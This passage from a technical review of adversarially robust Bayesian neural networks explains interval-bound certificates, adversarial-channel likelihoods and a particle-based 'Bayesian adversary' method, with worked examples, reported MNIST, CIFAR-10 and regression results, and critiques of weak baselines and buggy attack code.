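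Arce and colleagues describe their criticism as formal and do not judge how useful BAL is in practice. (Their alternative models the attack as random corruption of the input, within a single joint distribution.) A network can learn from varied attacks, and gain from averaging over varied weights, even if those weights do not come from a posterior. But the reported improvement was slight and predates AutoAttack by two years, so it is weak evidence that BAL makes networks more robust.

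## Can certified bounds or a distribution over attacks replace the single worst-case attack?

Adv-BNN and the particle method train on whatever perturbation PGD finds, which may not be the worst one. Two other approaches avoid this dependence. The first bounds the harm that any perturbation within the budget can do. This gives a proof of robustness, but the published results are for simple networks and mostly small budgets. The second averages over a distribution of attacks, which can give a proper likelihood but no guarantee against the worst attack.

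### Interval bound propagation

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, use interval bound propagation (IBP), which earlier work developed for deterministic networks. IBP starts with the range of values that the attacker can give each input and computes a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. If the inputs to a layer have ranges with midpoints $m$ and half-widths $r$, a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ produces ranges with

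$$\text{midpoints } Wm+b,\qquad \text{half-widths } |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then acts on both ends of each range, so a range from −0.1 to 0.3 becomes 0 to 0.3.

An example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes, A and B. The input is (0.6, 0.4), the true class is A, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1.

| Quantity | Clean value | Range from IBP |
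|---|---|---|
| Input $x_1$ | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Input $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Neuron $h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$ | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Neuron $h_2=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)$ | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Score of A, $2h_1+2h_2$ | 2.4 | 1.6 to 3.2 |
| Score of B, $h_2$ | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

IBP computes a lower bound on the true class's probability by combining that class's lowest score with the highest score of every other class. Here the scores are 1.6 and 1.2, which give A a probability of 59.9%. No perturbation within the budget can push the probability below that, so the prediction is guaranteed to remain A.

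The true minimum is higher, at 73.1%. IBP treats the neurons as if they could all take their worst values at once, but $h_1$ is lowest when $x_2$ is high and $h_2$ when $x_2$ is low, so no single input produces both. With a budget of 0.2, the IBP bound falls to 45.0% and the certificate fails, although the true minimum is still 69.0%. A failed certificate therefore doesn't mean an adversarial example exists.

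Linear bound propagation tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs, which gives tighter bounds than interval bound propagation (IBP) but takes more computation. IBP needs two matrix multiplications per layer where an ordinary forward pass needs one, so it takes much less computation than a ten-step PGD attack.

### A likelihood built on the bound

Wicker and colleagues train with a likelihood that mixes the clean prediction with the worst one:

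$$\lambda\,p(y\mid x,w)+(1-\lambda)\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}p(y\mid x+\delta,w)$$

They replace the minimum with its IBP bound and set $\lambda=0.25$ in the main experiments. In the example, the value would be 0.25 × 0.802 + 0.75 × 0.731 = 0.749 with the exact minimum, and it is 0.650 with the IBP bound.

Training raises this IBP value, a lower bound on the true value. If it reaches 1 on every training image, none of those images has an adversarial example within the budget. PGD, by contrast, overestimates the worst-case likelihood when its search misses the minimum.

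The mixture comes from treating the attacker's budget as random, equal to zero with probability $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ otherwise. Wicker and colleagues call the result a well-defined probability, but the worst-case attack is still chosen separately for each label, so training targets a robust posterior rather than an ordinary one.

Because the bound is differentiable, any inference method that uses the gradient of the log-likelihood can use it. Wicker and colleagues tried five:

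- Bayes by Backprop.
- NoisyAdam and VOGN, two variational methods that rescale their updates using the curvature of the loss.
- SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that ordinary gradient descent passes through.
- HMC, with the new likelihood in the density that it samples from.

The HMC run was very short, discarding three samples and keeping 25. For robust training, it started from a network already trained with gradient descent.

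### Certifying an averaged prediction

A BNN's prediction is an average over sampled networks, so the certificate has to cover the average. Wicker and colleagues run IBP on each network, then average the lower bounds for the true label and the upper bounds for each other label. If the true label's average lower bound is higher than every other label's average upper bound, no allowed perturbation can change the predicted label. For example, with two classes and two networks whose lower bounds for the true label are 90% and 30%, the average is 60%, so the certificate holds even though the second network might fail on its own.

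This method considers each network's worst perturbation separately, so its bound doesn't reflect the robustness gained by averaging networks that fail on different perturbations. The averaged prediction of networks A and B from the discussion of Adv-BNN was correct under both perturbations, but their averaged lower bound is at most 5%. The particle method's robustness seemed to come mostly from such differences, so this certificate would probably capture little of it.

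The proof holds for a fixed set of sampled weights. If the network draws new weights for each prediction, Wicker and colleagues suggest using a concentration inequality, which limits how far an average of random draws is likely to be from its expected value. Suppose there are two classes and the lower bounds average 60% over $q$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the average falls below 50% is at most 13.5% for 100 new draws and at most 0.005% for 500.

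The certificate applies to the sampled weights however they were obtained, so it doesn't depend on how well $q$ approximates a posterior. The dispute over Bayesian inference affects how to interpret the network's uncertainty, but not the proof.

### Certified results

On MNIST, Wicker and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and a budget of 0.1. With ordinary Bayesian training, IBP certified none of the test images. Training on PGD attacks gave about 80% robust accuracy under PGD, but certified accuracy was still zero. Training on the IBP bound gave similar accuracy under PGD and certified accuracy of up to 75%, with SWAG achieving the highest value.

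The best certified accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 73% at the same budget. On CIFAR-10 it was 50% at a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. The CIFAR-10 network had two convolutional layers and a clean accuracy of around 60%. Feng and colleagues also note that certified guarantees apply only to perturbations much smaller than those the standard attacks use.

The result for PGD training is zero partly because IBP bounds are loose. The exact solver mentioned earlier proved a robust accuracy of 96.7% at the same MNIST budget for a small deterministic network trained with PGD. A network can therefore be robust even when IBP cannot certify it, and training on the IBP bound produces networks for which that bound is tight.

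To reduce this bias, Wicker and colleagues also used linear bound methods to find the largest budget at which they could certify each image. On CIFAR-10, IBP training roughly doubled the average certified budget compared with ordinary training, while PGD training did not increase it. On Fashion-MNIST, however, PGD training improved certified accuracy more when they measured it with linear bounds.

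Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.75 to 0.25 raised the certified accuracy of Bayes by Backprop on MNIST by about 50 points. Drawing the training budget from an exponential or Rayleigh distribution raised accuracy under PGD by 4 to 5 points on average for networks trained with PGD, but made IBP training worse. Both distributions sometimes produce budgets well above the intended one, where IBP bounds are probably too loose to be useful.

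Wicker and colleagues also report better uncertainty estimates. Ordinary BNNs trained on CIFAR-10 were more confident about unfamiliar photographs of house numbers than about CIFAR-10 images. IBP training reversed this for every method except SWAG. It also made the networks less certain about CIFAR-10 images. Higher entropy on unfamiliar images is useful for rejecting them, but it doesn't show that the networks are calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities match how often they are right.

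The experiments compare inference methods with each other, not with a deterministic network trained on the same bound. They show that BNNs can have certificates, but not that a distribution over weights makes the certificates stronger.

### Do the errors in the attack code matter?

Feng and colleagues found two familiar errors in the attack code: it applied softmax twice, and it averaged the gradients of separate losses. For HMC on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.1, the code gave a robust accuracy of 40%. After correcting the errors, they reported around 6%, close to the result for their own HMC network.

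The certificates don't use an attack, so these errors don't affect them. No attack can reduce accuracy below a valid certified value on the same images. If an attack reduces a network's accuracy to 6%, its certified accuracy on those images is therefore at most 6%.

The errors do undermine the results measured with PGD. Wicker and colleagues reported that among ordinarily trained BNNs, those with more faithful approximations of the posterior were more robust to PGD. The same claim failed in the corrected tests of earlier work. If the PGD-trained networks were trained with the same faulty attack, they were a weaker baseline than they should have been.

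### The adversarial channel

A certificate covers every attack within the budget, including ones that no real attacker would find. Arce and colleagues instead model the attacker's likely behavior as an adversarial channel, a probability distribution $p(x'\mid x,w)$ over the corrupted inputs $x'$ that an attacker may produce from a clean input $x$. The channel may depend on the weights $w$, since the attacker may know the network. It can be Gaussian noise, a PGD attack with noise added to its result, a random choice among several attacks, or a second network that learns to generate attacks.

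For the defence at training time, they assume that each label comes from a hidden corrupted version of the training image. The likelihood of the label is then an average over the channel:

$$p_{\text{ch}}(y\mid x,w)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x'\mid x,w)}\big[p(y\mid x',w)\big]$$

Unlike the worst-case likelihood, the averaged likelihood sums to exactly one over the labels, because it averages probability distributions using the same channel for every label. Multiplying it by the prior gives an ordinary posterior for a model with corrupted inputs. This model is consistent, although its assumption that the labels were produced from corrupted inputs is false, since people labelled the clean images.

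### The tractable bound

The ELBO for this model contains the logarithm of an average over attacks, which is awkward to estimate from samples. Arce and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to move the logarithm inside the average, which gives a lower bound on the ELBO:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{x_i'\sim p(x'\mid x_i,w)}\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i',w)\big]\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

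Each training step draws weights from $q$, draws attacks on those weights from the channel, and updates $q$ using the loss on the attacked images.

The bound also changes which attacks contribute most to the update. Suppose the channel produces two equally likely attacks, and the network gives the true label a probability of 90% under one and 10% under the other. The last two columns of the table show each attack's contribution, with the attacked images held fixed.

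| Objective | Loss | Weight on the weak attack | Weight on the strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel likelihood | 0.69 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Tractable bound | 1.20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worst case | 2.30 | 0 | 1 |

Training with the exact likelihood gives most weight to the attack that the network already resists. This is reasonable if the model treats the corruption as random, because the weak attack explains the observed label better. It is the wrong emphasis for a defence, so the approximation may well work better than the exact likelihood.

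But the approximation is less rigorous. Maximising the bound brings $q$ closer to a distribution proportional to the prior times the exponential of the average log-probability, and this exponential can again sum to less than one over the labels. The method as trained therefore approximates a generalised posterior that averages over attacks instead of using the worst one.

Arce and colleagues also describe how to estimate the gradient of the original ELBO by drawing several attacks per image and weighting each by the probability the network gives to the true label. The estimate is biased, but the bias vanishes as the number of draws grows.

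### Defence at prediction time

The second defence trains the network normally and tries to undo the attack when an input arrives. Given a corrupted $x'$, it infers which clean images could have produced it and averages the network's predictions for them. This requires a distribution over clean images, and Arce and colleagues simply use the training set. The prediction is then

$$\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_{si}\,p(y\mid x_i,w_s),\qquad v_{si}=\frac{p(x'\mid x_i,w_s)}{\sum_k p(x'\mid x_k,w_s)}$$

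where $w_s$ are samples from the posterior and $x_i$ are training images.

Suppose two training images lie at distances 1 and 2 from the corrupted input, and the channel is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The images then have weights of 0.82 and 0.18. If the network gives the digit 3 a probability of 95% on the first image and 10% on the second, the prediction for 3 is the weighted average, 79.5%. The network never processes the corrupted input, so the method works much like a comparison with nearest neighbours.

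This offline version treats all posterior samples equally. An online version gives more weight to the samples under which the observed corruption is more probable. If the channel doesn't depend on the network's weights, the two versions agree.

Randomised smoothing predicts from many noisy copies of an input and can certify its predictions. Arce and colleagues show that their defence reduces to a version of it under three assumptions: the network has a single setting of the weights, every clean image is equally plausible beforehand, and the channel is Gaussian noise. The practical version of the defence uses training images instead of treating all clean images as equally plausible, so the certificates don't apply to it.

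### Is min-max training a limit of the channel?

Arce and colleagues also claim that standard adversarial training is a special case of their training-time defence. The argument is short:

1. Write the log-posterior as the log-prior plus, for each example, the logarithm of the average probability of the label over the channel.
2. Let the channel shrink to a point mass, so that it always produces the input with the highest loss within the budget.
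3. The average then has one term, and its logarithm is minus the worst-case loss.
4. Keep only the weights with the highest posterior density and use a flat prior. Those weights minimise the sum of the worst-case losses, which is the min-max objective.

The algebra is right, but step 2 has a gap. The input with the highest loss depends on the true label, but the channel $p(x'\mid x,w)$ depends only on the image and the weights. The model generates the label from the corrupted image, so making the corruption depend on the label would be circular.

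If the channel may use the label, the proof recovers the min-max objective as a limit of the formula. But each label again faces its own attack, so the likelihood no longer sums to one over the labels, and the probability model that justifies the formula no longer holds. The channel could instead attack the label that the network predicts for the clean image. That label depends only on $x$ and $w$, so the likelihood stays valid, and the objective matches min-max training on every image that the network classifies correctly. On a misclassified image, however, the attack would push the prediction away from a wrong label, possibly towards the right one, so this channel does not recover min-max training in general.

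The same problem affects the experiments. The general channel in the appendix takes the label as an input, and so does the network that learns to generate attacks. Models trained this way may still be robust, but their likelihood isn't the normalised one in the theory.

### Results on MNIST

Arce and colleagues tested the defences on a small convolutional BNN with a mean-field Gaussian, using an ℓ2 budget of 2. The last column gives the average negative log-likelihood of the true label (lower is better).

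| Defence | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | 50-step PGD | Negative log-likelihood, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 44% | 14% | 14.90 |
| Noisy one-step channel | 96% | 81% | 67% | 3.56 |
| Mixed channel | 97% | 86% | 70% | 2.88 |
| Learned channel | 96% | 81% | 60% | 4.64 |
| Prediction time, offline | 87% | 80% | 77% | 10.71 |
| Prediction time, online | 89% | 83% | 81% | 4.10 |

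The noisy one-step channel takes one gradient step and adds Gaussian noise. The mixed channel adds only noise to 40% of images and attacks the rest with one step of length 1 on one of three losses. In the learned channel, a second network produces a random perturbation for each image and label, and training alternates between the two networks.

The noisy one-step and learned channels in the table train on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Training on attacked images alone reduced clean accuracy to 84% for the one-step channel and 59% for the learned one, and accuracy under PGD to 58% and 47%, respectively.

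The adversarial training baseline is weak, so the gap between 14% and 67% is not strong evidence for random attacks. The baseline trained on single-step attacks without noise, which can fail badly against longer searches, and the test used 50 steps. The comparison shows that adding noise greatly improves one-step training in this setting, much as a random start helps FGSM training. No network in the comparison trained on multi-step attacks, so we can't tell from it whether a channel does better than PGD training. The baseline also did worse than the undefended network under an attack on the entropy, at 79% against 89%, which suggests that something was wrong with its training.

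The difference between the mixed and noisy one-step channels is also small, at 3 points, while the standard deviation for the one-step channel over three test sets is 6 points.

None of the defences gives reliable probabilities under PGD. A model that assigned 10% to each of the ten digits would have a negative log-likelihood of 2.30, lower than every figure in the table. The prediction-time defences do worse than that uniform model even on clean images, with 3.46 for the online version and 10.18 for the offline one. The online version gets 89% of clean images right, so it must be extremely confident in many of its errors.

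The high accuracy of the prediction-time defences under PGD also needs careful testing, because their predictions pass through a weighting of training images that an attack has to differentiate through or bypass. On MNIST, the online version took 2,470 milliseconds per image, compared with 1.6 for ordinary prediction, even with only five posterior samples and 100 training images. Training with the mixed channel took 4.69 milliseconds per batch instead of 2.48 and added nothing to prediction time.

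Another test mixed digits with pictures of clothing and rejected the half of the images with the highest entropy. The attack was designed to make the network misclassify the digits with high uncertainty and be confident about the clothing. The mixed and learned channels had the highest accuracy at every attack strength. This is one of the few tests that attack the uncertainty of an adversarially trained BNN, as Feng and colleagues had asked for.

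### Results on regression

The same defences apply to regression, where the network predicts a number. The table gives the root-mean-square error without an attack and under PGD, again with an ℓ2 budget of 2.

| Defence | Wine, clean | Wine, PGD | Energy, clean | Energy, PGD | California, clean | California, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 15.19 | 2.32 | 8.55 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Adversarial training | 0.76 | 6.46 | 2.41 | 6.26 | 0.31 | 1.69 |
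| Mixed channel | 0.74 | 1.09 | 2.27 | 2.93 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Learned channel | 0.79 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 3.71 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Prediction time, online | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2.96 | 3.19 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

On the wine and energy data, the channels prevent most of the damage from the attack and barely raise clean error. On California house prices, however, the mixed channel has a larger error under PGD than the undefended network. The learned channel has almost the same error as the undefended network under PGD and a considerably larger one on clean data, but it gives better probabilities under attack, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.56 compared with 1.96.

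Adversarial training is about four times worse than no defence on the California data. This is another sign that the baseline doesn't represent what adversarial training can do.

### A random attacker and a fixed network

Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, keep a single setting of the weights and make only the attacker random. Their attacker starts from a uniform distribution over the budget and favours perturbations with a high loss:

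$$\pi_\gamma(\delta\mid w)\;\propto\;e^{\gamma L(x+\delta,\,y,\,w)}\qquad\text{for }\|\delta\|\le\epsilon$$

They call this a Bayesian adversary because the uniform distribution acts as a prior and the exponential as a likelihood. Training minimises the average loss under the adversary's distribution instead of the maximum loss. Apart from the prior on the weights, this objective is the tractable bound of Arce and colleagues with a particular channel and a single setting of the weights. BAL used a similar attacker but also sampled the weights, which led to its inconsistent conditionals. Here the weights minimise a single well-defined function, which avoids that problem.

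The parameter $\gamma$ controls how close the average loss is to the maximum loss. At $\gamma=0$ the attack is uniform noise, and as $\gamma$ grows the distribution concentrates on the worst perturbations. The paper says that the problem matches min-max training at $\gamma=0$, but this appears to be a slip for the limit of large $\gamma$. For example, if two possible perturbations cause losses of 3 and 0, the average loss is 1.5 at $\gamma=0$, 1.72 at $\gamma=0.1$ and 2.86 at $\gamma=1$.

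Images require a much larger $\gamma$, because nearly all perturbations within the budget are far from the worst one. Suppose the loss is linear and the worst ℓ∞ attack raises it by 3, with 784 pixels contributing equally. At $\gamma=1$, the random attacker raises the loss by only 0.004 on average. At $\gamma=1{,}000$, the average increase is 2.2, still about a quarter below the maximum.

The gradient of the average loss has two terms:

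$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}\big[\nabla_w L\big]+\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\gamma}\big(L,\nabla_w L\big)$$

When the distribution of attacks depends on the weights, the gradient of the average loss has two terms. The first holds the attacks fixed, and the second accounts for how their distribution shifts as the weights change. Danskin's theorem allows training to ignore this shift when the attack is a true maximum, but an average over random attacks needs the second term.

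### The particle method and its guarantees

Ding and colleagues estimate both terms with a method called Abram. For one training image, it works as follows:

1. Start $N$ perturbations, called particles, within the budget.
2. Move each particle a small step up the loss gradient, scaled by $\gamma$, and add Gaussian noise. Reflect any particle that would leave the budget back inside.
3. Estimate the two terms of the weight gradient from the current particles.
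4. Move the weights a small step against this gradient.
5. Return to step 2, keeping the particles where they are.

PGD training starts a new search at every update, whereas Abram's particles follow the weights as they change. The noise keeps the particles spread over the distribution, so they don't all settle at the nearest peak.

Ding and colleagues prove two results about an idealised version that runs in continuous time. The first is that, over any fixed period, the particle system approaches a limit as $N$ grows. When the particles move in $d > 4$ dimensions, the bound on the squared error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-2/d}$. An MNIST image has 784 dimensions, so halving this bound would take $2^{392}$ (about $10^{118}$) times as many particles. The theorem therefore gives no practical assurance for images, although the actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

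The second result is that the limiting process converges exponentially fast to the weights with the lowest average loss. It requires strong convexity in the weights, which Ding and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for deep learning. The weight gradient must also change very little when the distribution of attacks changes, which holds if the budget is small enough. Ding and colleagues' worked example, with a squared loss like that of linear regression, meets these conditions after they modify the loss near the edge of the budget.

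They then compared Abram with established methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It protected against some attacks, particularly those of the Bayesian adversary it trains on, but was weaker overall than training with optimisation-based attacks. This is expected when an average replaces the maximum, because a rare perturbation can have little effect on the average loss and still be the one that PGD finds.
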